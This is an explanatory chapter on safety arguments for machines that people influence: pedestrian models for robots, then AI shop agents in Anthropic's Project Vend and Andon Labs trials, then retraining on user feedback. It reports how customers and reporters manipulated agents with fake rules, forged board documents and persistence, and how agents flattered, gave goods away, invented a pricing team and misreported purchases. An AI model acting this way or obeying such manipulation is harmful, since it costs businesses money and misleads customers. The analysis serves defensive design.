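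But an assurance case has to show that the system is acceptably safe, and showing that someone else was to blame for an accident isn't enough. If a child runs into the road and is hurt, her injury still counts against the system's safety, even though she broke a rule, because she never agreed to it. The fifth rule helps because it requires the car to try to avoid her. When another road user breaks the rules, RSS has the car predict that they will keep accelerating or braking as they are now, and look for an escape on that basis. The proof doesn't cover people who do something else.

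### The worst case and the freezing robot

A developer who distrusts such contracts can plan for everything people are able to do. Reachability analysis calculates the reachable set, which is every position a person could occupy at a given moment. If the only limit is a top speed of 2 metres per second, the set is a circle whose radius grows by 2 metres every second. The machine then searches for a route that stays outside everyone's circle at every moment. If it finds one and the assumed limits on people's movement are correct, it won't hit anyone, whatever they decide to do.

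The circles grow quickly. A person in the middle of a pavement 3 metres wide could reach either edge within 0.75 seconds. A robot that needs a guaranteed route for the next ten seconds will not find one, even with a single pedestrian in sight.

It helps to require only that the robot can definitely stop in time when it sets off, and that it checks again a moment later. The delivery robot from the first section travels at 1.5 metres per second and stops within a second. If people move at up to 1.6 metres per second and we ignore the robot's own size, it can keep going as long as nobody is inside a circle with a radius of 1.6 metres, centred 1.5 metres ahead of it. That circle covers 8 square metres. On a station concourse with one person for every 4 square metres, it would contain two people on average, so the robot would hardly ever move.

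A planner that rules out every position a person might occupy can end up with no permitted route through a crowd, although people walk through the same crowd without trouble. This is called the freezing robot problem. It arises because the planner assumes that everyone might act in the worst possible way at once, so faster computers and better sensors don't solve it.

Engineers often exclude some of the worst cases. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes work in which Althoff and colleagues calculate the areas other road users could reach, but exclude behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible for a crash. Excluding that behaviour keeps the car moving, but it brings back the contracts of RSS. The method also guarantees only that the car won't cause a collision in the next second or two.

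### Letting people make room, or touching them

One reply to the freezing robot problem is cooperative planning. People get through crowds because they make room for each other, so a planner can include their reactions. It predicts where a man is likely to be if the robot starts to move to his left, rather than everywhere he could be in two seconds. It then chooses movements for the robot that fit the movements it expects from everyone else. In the terms used earlier, the planner models coupling instead of treating people as a disturbance.

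The robot now relies on those people to move, and they may not know what it needs from them. Paez-Granados, Gupta and Billard point out in *Unfreezing Social Navigation* (2022) that pedestrians may expect a robot to be more agile than it is. Most service robots can't step sideways and have few clear ways to show where they are about to go. A pedestrian who leaves enough room for another person may leave too little for the robot.

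If the developer makes the robot stop whenever people don't make room, the argument about collisions doesn't have to assume that they will. The robot then needs their cooperation only to make progress. But it must start moving before it can detect whether people are cooperating, and in a dense crowd it may by then be too close to them for the worst-case guarantee to hold.

The other response is to accept that the robot will sometimes touch people and to make that contact safe. Paez-Granados and colleagues argue that freezing on contact can endanger people, because pedestrians don't expect it and may stumble over the robot. Their controller measures the force on the robot's bumper, limits it, and slides the robot round the person.

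They tested it on a 45-kilogram robot that carries a standing passenger. The robot drove into a person who stood still, five times at each of four speeds from 0.5 to 1.25 metres per second, with a target force of 45 newtons. The average force at each speed was between 43 and 53 newtons, well below the 130 newtons they cite as the average pain threshold for the lower leg. But the first impact peaked at over 150 newtons in most cases. The controller needed about a second to bring the force under control, or nearly two at the highest speed, and only the padding protects the person during that time.

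In a second experiment, someone jumped out from behind another pedestrian faster than the robot could respond. The robot hit him, slid round him and touched nobody else. The experiment included only three runs with each of two steering methods.

These results show that the controller works on a cooperative adult. In the speed tests, the robot hit only the researchers, who knew what was coming, and a collision at an adult's shin height would hit a toddler at about chest height. The method also assumes a single point of contact, but people may press on the robot from several sides in a crowd dense enough to freeze it. The researchers list multiple contacts as future work. They also note that the published pain thresholds come from a standard for robot arms, and that no equivalent exists for collisions with light vehicles.

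### Predicting abuse in a shopping mall

Cooperative planning predicts what most people will do in the next few seconds. Researchers in Osaka attempted the harder task of predicting the kind of robot abuse by children described in an earlier section, so that a social robot in a shopping mall could leave before the abuse began.

They collected 185 interactions between children and the robot, 19 of them abusive, and fitted a formula for the risk:

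log-odds of abuse = −3.084 + 0.5935 × number of other children + 0.003218 × seconds

The odds are the chance that abuse happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Raising e to the power of the log-odds gives the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. For a lone child after 30 seconds, the log-odds are −2.987, the odds are 0.050 and the probability is 0.048.

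The researchers gave 0.048 as the probability for two children after 30 seconds, but their own formula gives 0.084. They seem to have left out the second child. With this error, a robot whose threshold lies between the two numbers would stay when it should leave.

| Children present | After 30 seconds | After 2 minutes | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| Two | 8% | 11% | 18% |
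| Four | 23% | 29% | 42% |

The number of children present affects the risk of abuse much more than the length of the interaction does. Each additional child multiplies the odds of abuse by 1.8, as much as another three minutes of interaction. A robot that left whenever the risk reached 10% would stay with a lone child for about four and a half minutes and with two children for a minute and a half, and would leave three children immediately. It would therefore leave many groups who meant no harm. These figures are rough because they rest on 19 abusive interactions.

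The researchers combined the formula with a simulation of how pedestrians walk, so that the robot could predict where it was likely to be abused and choose a way to escape. When they tested this system in the mall, 1 of 26 children abused the robot, compared with 7 of 31 without the system.

A fall from 23% to 4% is large, but the numbers of children are small. The researchers' chi-squared test gives a probability of about 0.04 that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the system had no effect, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are low, and here the expected count is only about four abusive children in each group. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives about 0.06. If one more child in the second group had abused the robot, neither result would have been close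 to the threshold.

Both tests also assume that each child decides independently. But the researchers' own formula suggests that children encourage each other, so seven abusive children may be only two or three groups. The trial is promising evidence that the robot can avoid some abuse, but it was too small to show how much.

Some children also learned how to stop the robot from escaping. It halted when something pressed its bumper, a sensible precaution around children, so those who discovered this could hold it in place. Even if the prediction was perfectly accurate, the robot could not act on it. The developer can't simply disconnect the bumper, because the robot might then push over a child who was in its way by accident.

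### What remains unproved when people adapt

Hasuo illustrates the behaviour that the RSS proof excludes with a comet that hits the car in front and stops it dead. The car behind would not be responsible for the crash, and he applies the same reasoning to a reckless driver who cuts in. This works for deciding who is liable, but reckless driving, unlike comet strikes, might become more common because self-driving cars leave larger gaps. If reckless drivers find that a self-driving car always brakes to restore its gap, some will cut in more often. The number of crashes the proof excludes would then rise, even though the proof would remain correct.

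Stating a limit therefore doesn't prove that people will keep to it once they are used to the machine. As explained earlier, recordings of people reacting to other drivers or older software can't show whether they will. Under the IEEE 3321 guide, developers update their assumptions as a scene unfolds, but a city's habits change over months, and detecting that change requires monitoring after the car goes into service.

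Worst-case planning with a physical limit avoids that weakness, but it does not prove that the robot will make progress, because people can still delay it by standing nearby. Allowing safe contact partly solves this, since the robot can slide round a single person who blocks it. But two children could still block it by standing on either side, and a child who enjoys being nudged might come back to be nudged again.

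Statistical prediction is the most vulnerable of the three, because the machine's response to a prediction changes the behaviour being predicted. The Osaka formula describes children who met a robot that stayed. Once the robot leaves, some may lose interest and others may chase it, and the 185 interactions don't show which is more common. The field test is better evidence, since its 26 children did meet a robot that escaped, but it can't show what they would do on their tenth visit.

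Simulating people doesn't avoid the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts a car's accident rate almost perfectly. The developer then updates the driving software, and about once in a hundred million times the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old version never did this, so the simulator could have passed every check without modelling how people react to such behaviour.

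A developer can limit the damage from wrong predictions by using predictions only where a mistake would do little harm. If the Osaka robot misjudges a group of children, usually the robot gets kicked or a child is disappointed. A wrong prediction shouldn't cause a collision as long as the robot keeps to a speed limit near people and doesn't relax it when the prediction is favourable.

A robotaxi that passes a pavement at 43 km/h is safe only if nobody there steps out at 2 metres per second. To be safe if someone did, it would have to slow to 11 km/h. Its developer may have good reasons for the higher speed, such as how rarely people step out, but those reasons are statistical. The developer should therefore state in the safety argument how often people are assumed to step out and how many injuries are expected at that rate, instead of presenting a formula as proof that the car will always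 stop in time.

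## Customers who steer an AI agent by talking to it

What a customer can write to an AI agent has no limit comparable to a pedestrian's top speed, which a developer who wants to be certain can plan for. A customer whose first message fails can also try another straight away. The developer therefore has to restrict what the agent can charge, pay out, promise or buy.

When an agent runs a shop, the usual harm is lost money rather than injury. This harm still belongs in an assurance case, because an agent is not fit to run a shop if customers can persuade it to make decisions that bankrupt the business. Customers can also lose money if they act on false information from the agent.

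### Facts, requests and claims of authority

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that the milk in the fridge has gone off, asks for 10% off a box of tea, and claims that head office has halved all prices this week. The agent should probably act on the report about the milk, and it can refuse the discount. If head office really had halved prices, that would determine what the agent charges, but the customer has no authority to change prices.

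An ordinary till keeps these things apart, because only someone logged in as a manager can change its prices, whatever a customer says to the cashier. An AI agent's language model, however, receives all three messages as text, along with the owner's instructions. Markers in the text show which parts came from the owner, and developers train models to give those parts more weight. This makes the model likely to follow the owner but doesn't guarantee it. If a customer writes that he speaks for the owner, the model has to determine from the text whether to accept the claim.

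The software around the model can help by checking who is writing, for example with a password, because clever wording can't change the result of that check. But a password doesn't verify what the customer says. A customer logged in to her own account can still falsely claim that her parcel never came.

An agent that refuses almost every unjustified request can still give in to a customer who keeps trying. If 100 testers each make one unjustified request to a hypothetical agent that refuses 99% of them, about one tester succeeds, and the agent looks fairly robust. But if one customer tries 100 times and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one works is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a customer can learn from each refusal what to change. Anyone who finds a wording that works can also share it with others.

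### A month as a shopkeeper

The best-documented case is a shop that the AI company Anthropic opened in its San Francisco office in 2025 with Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also posed as the agent's wholesalers. The agent's instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

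The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much worse at refusing bad deals. Customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then got it to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

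One employee jokingly asked for a cube of the heavy metal, and others then wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came when it bought a large batch that would be sold at a loss.

A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests because it should refuse them no matter who asks. Discounts are harder because some are good business, so the agent has to judge each case, usually from reasons the customer gives. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree.

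Some of the losses came from the agent's poor judgement rather than from persuasion. For example, a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

Customers could also talk the agent into better decisions, but these didn't last. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

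### A supervisor built on the same model

Anthropic then moved the shop to newer versions of Claude, improved its instructions and gave it better tools, including a display of what the shop had paid for each item. Anthropic also added more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

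Anthropic also gave the agent a supervisor, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. The supervisor set sales targets, and under its rules every financial decision needed its approval. One aim was to stop the shop agent from handing out discounts and free items.

After the supervisor was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. The supervisor refused more than 100 requests from the shop agent to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in both cases the shop gave up all the revenue.

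A shop can easily end up worse off this way. In an invented example, a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 in a month, which costs it $300. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the discounts cost $40 and the refunds cost $300, for a total of $340. A developer who limits discounts therefore also has to watch everything else the agent can give away. Anthropic thinks the real shop may have started making money in spite of its supervisor.

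The fall in discounts had other causes besides the supervisor. Anthropic attributed it partly to better instructions, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

The supervisor and the shop agent had many of the same blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to their running on the same underlying model. If each agent wrongly approves one unjustified request in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 100 gets past both. If the same messages fool both, one in ten still gets through and the second check adds nothing. A developer whose safety argument multiplies the two error rates needs evidence that the errors are unrelated, and is unlikely to find it when both agents run on the same model.

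The agents together missed a legal problem when an engineer asked to lock in a January price for a large quantity of onions. The supervisor praised the idea and proposed terms for 400 pounds. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

The supervisor was probably also at a disadvantage because it received the customer's case from the shop agent. If the customer had already persuaded the shop agent, the agent's request to the supervisor was likely to leave out the reasons for refusing.

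Using a different model for the supervisor should help, but perhaps not much. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines with more than 500 users, run at various times by six models. It describes all the lab's agents as very sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The lab has other AI models watch the agents for misbehaviour, but to save money it shows them only a short stretch of messages at a time, and they often can't check whether an agent is telling the truth. Even a supervisor with better judgement would need information it may not have, such as whether a parcel arrived.

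### Why fixed procedures helped more

One of the most effective changes in the second phase was a checklist. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to look up its price and delivery time before it answered. The agent's quotes went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

The checklist probably worked better than the supervisor because it brought in a fact from outside the conversation, while the supervisor mostly reconsidered the customer's argument. A customer can argue that a tungsten cube should be cheap, but that doesn't change what the supplier charges.

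The checklist was still only an instruction, and the model could fail to follow it. Another of Anthropic's precautions did not depend on the model. The agent could not pay for anything, so a person had to make every purchase, including any that a customer had talked the agent into.

The agent on one of Andon Labs' own machines had no such limit on its promises. It announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and told one customer that this included a Tesla Cybertruck. Another customer found nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later, so the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A third customer, called Ben in the report, bought 1,000 of these $50 credits. When the agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, he told it to do the sum again, and it agreed that he should have $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After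 $13 of other orders, he had $48,987 left.

The lab counts this as a loss of $49,000. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. It could still do so because there was a delay between accepting an order and buying the goods. A simple rule in the payment software that credit can't be sold below its face value would have prevented the problem without relying on someone to question the happy hour.

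Human review also protected bystanders outside the shop. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A person reviewed the email, and it was never sent.

### The newsroom trial

Anthropic's employees had grown used to the shop, so the company lent a machine to *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tried the set-ups from both phases. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that reporters had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". It also ordered a live fish and offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes. According to the headline, it lost hundreds of dollars.

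In another passage quoted by FlowingData, a journalist told the agent that it was breaking a company rule on disclosing people's identities and had to stop charging. The rule was plainly fake, but the agent set every price to zero. His message combined a false statement with a false claim of authority, and the agent had no record of the newspaper's real rules to check it against.

The supervisor did not prevent this from happening again. According to the newspaper, a reporter produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the supervisor's powers. Both agents eventually accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

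The loss was only hundreds of dollars because the machine was small. An agent with the same weakness that ran a warehouse could lose far more. The trial doesn't show how often ordinary customers would try such things, since these reporters set out to break the machine. It does show that the agent's own judgement can't be relied on to keep prices above zero.

A newer agent, Andon Labs' Vendo, did better in 2026, when about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested it while it was buying supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In a forged letter from the hotel, an editor named senior *Fortune* staff and told the agent to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected the letter, and it also refused to buy firearms.

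The agent had more trouble with the number of requests. When dozens arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies only just arrived in time. Customers can disrupt an agent without deceiving it, just by all talking to it at once, so a developer should test it with as many customers as it will have in use.

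### Two businesses open to the public

Office workers and journalists who enjoy breaking things are unusual customers. In 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses that anyone could walk into.

The first was Andon Market in San Francisco. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the lab signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock (including books, candles and games), set the prices and opening hours, and hired staff. The lab formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

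By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, a loss of about $8,000 a month. The figures come from an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. Sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. To buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, he had to pick up a telephone and ask the agent, which replied that it didn't sell lollipops. He corrected it and paid. An honest customer can also misdirect an agent if it mishears him.

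It isn't clear how much the agent decides alone. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice on Andon Market's website, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and takes difficulties to "the Board". The SFGate reporter thought that people still had to approve every decision. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. The agent's account of itself is weak evidence, especially because Andon Labs' agents have made up facts about how they work. When someone asked the agent running one of the company's vending machines who made sure prices were fair, it made up a four-person pricing team and named its members.

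In August the agent recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan, it had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until Andon Labs told it to search its memory. The agent could lose track of a discount rule in the same way if the only copy is in its notes, and a customer may then get a discount only because the agent has forgotten the rule.

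The second business is Andon Café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona gives orders to human baristas. Mona ran on Google's Gemini when the café opened in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000. Within a month, the café had spent more than $16,000 of that and made $5,700 in sales, according to Associated Press figures cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The agent had bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed its limited memory, explaining that the agent lost track of old orders once they dropped out of the text the model could take in.

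The agent also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to the lab's own account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

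Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was still struggling in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's takings.

Neither business has reported that customers persuaded its agent to make ruinous decisions. The known losses come from unwanted stock, weak sales and the cost of the model. This is mildly encouraging, but both businesses have had few customers, and a café with ten purchases a day gives very little information about what would happen in a chain with ten thousand.

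### Three earlier chatbots

Customers were steering companies' chatbots before these experiments began. In December 2023, a man got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell him a new car for $1 and call the offer legally binding. The dealer did not sell him the car and took the chatbot down. A month later, a customer trying to find a missing parcel got the chatbot of the delivery company DPD to swear and write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed an update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. Both companies were embarrassed but lost little else.

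The customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) lost money although he had not tried to trick the airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

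British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

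Other courts don't have to follow this tribunal, but its reasoning is a sensible starting point for a developer. A company should expect to bear the loss when a customer reasonably relies on what its agent says. Someone who coaxed an agent into offering a car for $1 would find it much harder to show that he reasonably relied on the offer.

### Limits that hold whatever the customer says

An earlier section suggested listing what people can make a machine do, rather than everything they might say to it, and this list is short for a shop agent.

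| Output | What a customer might say | What could go wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | "Staff get half off" | The shop sells at a loss | The checkout rejects any price below what the shop paid |
| Refund | "My parcel never came" | The shop pays back someone who kept the goods | The payment system repays each order once at most, and never more than the customer paid |
| Promise | "Can I claim the reduction later?" | The customer spends money because of a false answer | The agent can issue credit and contracts only on terms that a person has approved |
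| Order | "Get 50 of these and I'll buy them all" | The shop is left with goods that nobody wants | The customer pays first, and a person approves large purchases |

Software or a person enforces each limit, so the agent can't change it. If the agent could edit the record of what the shop paid for an item, a customer might persuade it to enter zero. The supervisor in Project Vend had a rule against profit margins under 50%, but the rule existed only as a message from one agent to another.

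Limits on single transactions don't limit the total, because customers can keep coming back. Suppose the payment system also stops automatic refunds once they total $100 in a day. The shop can then lose at most $700 a week through them, whatever anyone writes, and an engineer can test this without predicting what customers will write. This is a stronger kind of claim than one about walking speed, which a pedestrian can always break by running.

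However, a daily limit could let one persistent customer use up the $100 by nine in the morning, and honest customers would have to wait until the next day. A lower limit for each customer would help, as would passing further requests to staff.

Promises are the hardest to control because the agent's words alone can do the harm. The software can stop the agent from creating $50,000 of credit, but it can't as easily stop the agent from telling a grieving man that he can claim a refund later. The developer can make the agent quote the approved policy word for word when a customer asks about one, and can check samples of its answers. Some false answers will still reach customers, so the company should set money aside to honour them.

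Human approval limits an agent only if someone is available to respond, has time to think, and can see more than the agent's summary. Andon Labs handles refunds manually. Once, when its staff were slow to respond, the agent acting as chief executive wrote notes about a "nuclear" payment crisis while customers waited for their money. Willison wants a person to approve whatever such agents send to outsiders, who bear some of the burden of the experiments.

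### What honest customers pay

All these limits make the shop less useful to people who mean no harm. The checkout rule stops the agent from selling yesterday's sandwiches cheaply at closing time. Payment in advance inconveniences customers who want to see the goods first. An agent can also be too cautious. The *Fortune* agent, for example, refused to buy edible insects, an unusual but fairly harmless request at a conference.

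Limiting what the agent can do is usually better than making it more suspicious. A suspicious agent has to decide who is lying, and it will sometimes insult a bereaved customer or believe a convincing liar. A cap on refunds applies equally to both, and most honest customers will never reach it.

How strict a company should be depends partly on how many customers are dishonest. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month, averaging $15 each, and 20 of them are false. If the agent pays them all, the false ones cost the shop $300. Having an employee check every request at $2 each would cost $2,000 and make 980 honest customers wait for their money, so paying automatically is clearly better.

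Now suppose people hear that the agent never asks questions, and false requests rise to 200 a month, costing $3,000. Checking all 1,180 requests would cost $2,360, so it is now worthwhile if the employee can spot nearly all the false ones, even though the agent and its honest customers haven't changed. A developer could start by paying small refunds automatically, have staff check a random sample, and tighten the rule if the share of false requests rises.

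## Systems that learn from the people who use them

A shop that starts checking refund requests after false ones become common has learned from its customers, but an employee had to notice the false requests and change the rule. Chatbots often adjust to their users without any employee stepping in. An assurance case covers a particular version of a system, so the developer needs to know when users have, in effect, turned it into a different one.

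### Minutes, weeks and months

A chatbot's underlying model does not change during a conversation. It writes each reply from the text so far, including the customer's messages and its own earlier replies. The two-hundredth reply therefore comes from the model that the developer tested, but it responds to a text that no tester wrote. The assurance case still describes the right model, but tests of three messages each are weak evidence of how that model will behave with customers who talk for hours.

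Many chatbots also keep notes about a person from one conversation to the next. The model stays the same, but each customer uses it with their own file of notes, so a developer who tests with an empty file tests only what new customers get.

Retraining changes the model for everyone, including people who never rated anything. The developer collects ratings or conversations from many people and trains a new version on them, which may take weeks or months. Test results for the old version are then evidence about a system no longer in use.

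Researchers have begun to measure how memory affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 questions with and without stored memories. Without memories, the models were substantially less sycophantic, but on average about 30% of their answers were still marked as sycophantic. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that marked the answers had access to the memories even then, and may have counted an answer as sycophantic when it matched them by chance. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was poor at building the profiles.

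A chatbot with memory can also make a new kind of mistake by confirming that a customer told it something that isn't in its notes. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests for this.

### When retraining settles and when it runs away

Developers often retrain a model because people's behaviour has changed, but the new version may change it again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this cycle ends. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes it harder for her to repay.

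Let θ be the model's settings, and D(θ) the data that people produce while a model with those settings is in use. Retraining finds the settings that would have worked best on the latest data:

new θ = the settings with the lowest average loss on data from D(old θ)

The loss is a penalty for fitting the data badly. A model is stable if retraining would give the same model back.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends partly on how strongly people react. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the settings change:

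distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance". If each set were a heap of earth, this distance would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting both how much earth is moved and how far.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best settings, and β limits how quickly its slope can change with the settings or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the condition requires εβ/γ to be less than 1.

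An invented delivery robot shows both outcomes, using a formula from the paper's appendix. When someone is in its way, the robot waits a set time before asking them to move. Each month, the developer resets the wait to the average time people took to move the month before. Suppose people take 1 second plus ε times the robot's current wait, because they see no hurry until it asks:

new wait = 1 + ε × old wait

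If the loss is the squared difference between the wait and the time people took, β and γ are equal, so the wait settles when ε is below 1.

| Month | Wait if ε = 0.5 | Wait if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0 s |
| 1 | 1 s | 1 s |
| 2 | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 3 | 1.75 s | 4.75 s |
| 4 | 1.88 s | 8.13 s |
| 10 | 2.00 s | 113 s |

In the first case the wait approaches 2 seconds. In the second, the robot stands still for almost two minutes by month 10, even though every monthly update accurately summarised what people had just done. Real pedestrians would eventually get bored and leave, but the developer couldn't use the theorem to predict when.

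Retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. If an app predicts a traffic jam, drivers may all take another road, so the jam never forms. When the app is retrained on data from the empty road, it predicts no jam and the drivers return. In a simulation based on real credit records, Perdomo and colleagues found that a repeatedly retrained credit model settled when loan applicants adjusted to it slightly and oscillated when they adjusted a lot.

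A stable model isn't necessarily safe, since stability means only that retraining would no longer change it. It may not even be the most accurate. In another of the paper's examples, predicting that a coin is biased makes it more biased. The most accurate model overstates the bias, because doing so makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. By the same logic, a developer who rewards long-run accuracy could end up with a model that makes people more predictable.

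The theorem does not cover today's chatbots, because a neural network's loss generally lacks the bowl shape that the proof requires. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the requirement about shape but needs a stronger assumption about how people react. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) needs no assumption about people's reactions. In its method, the developer retrains many times and then chooses at random among the versions produced. To assure such a system, the developer would have to show that every version is safe, because any of them might serve a customer. The proof for this kind of retraining also requires a bowl-shaped loss.

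Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same behaviour in people, whenever the developer deploys it. That is doubtful for people who have had a year to get used to a robot. The theory is still useful because it identifies something worth estimating, which is how sensitive people's behaviour is to changes in the model. The developer could estimate this by giving two slightly different versions to random groups and comparing how people behave. A short trial would probably underestimate the sensitivity, since rumours and habits take time to spread.

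### Hostile teachers

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

It isn't clear how much Microsoft's Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as a system that learned from the wrong ones. PCWorld reported that Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked, and that many people suspected the command "repeat after me". If Tay was just copying, the attackers needed only a single conversation, and a filter on its training data would not have stopped them. Some people also believed that Tay learned the phrases it repeated, which a filter might have helped prevent.

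In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) at Meta trained a model to recognise unsafe messages from 200 examples that simulated users had labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Half the users were helpers who labelled correctly, and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The model misclassified 31% of new messages, compared with 4% when all the users were helpers.

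The best filter used each user's whole record. It trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. If a user's labels differed from the predictions too often, the filter discarded everything from that user. Otherwise, it removed only the labels that differed. This reduced the error rate to 12%, close to the 8% that the researchers got by removing all the incorrect labels and no others. However, nearly half the examples the filter removed had correct labels.

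None of the filters reduced the error rate when trolls submitted only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The rate was 21% with no filter, and the filter that worked best against ordinary trolls raised it to 28%. Ju and colleagues did not test repeated rounds of learning, so the experiment can't show whether errors would build up from one release to the next.

Filtering out unusual feedback works against a minority of vandals. But if most customers sincerely prefer flattery, their ratings will agree with one another and pass through the filter.

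### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy back.

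OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of customers who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and began returning to the previous version the next day.

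The trial with customers was poor evidence that the model did not flatter people, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the model. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce a flattering model, and that model will then score well on the same ratings.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems at another company, which was training a chatbot already in service. Customers often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then rate the final answer highly. Many ratings come at the end of a conversation, when people are exchanging pleasantries. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore favours long answers and flattery. The developers stopped training directly on the predictions and now use them only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

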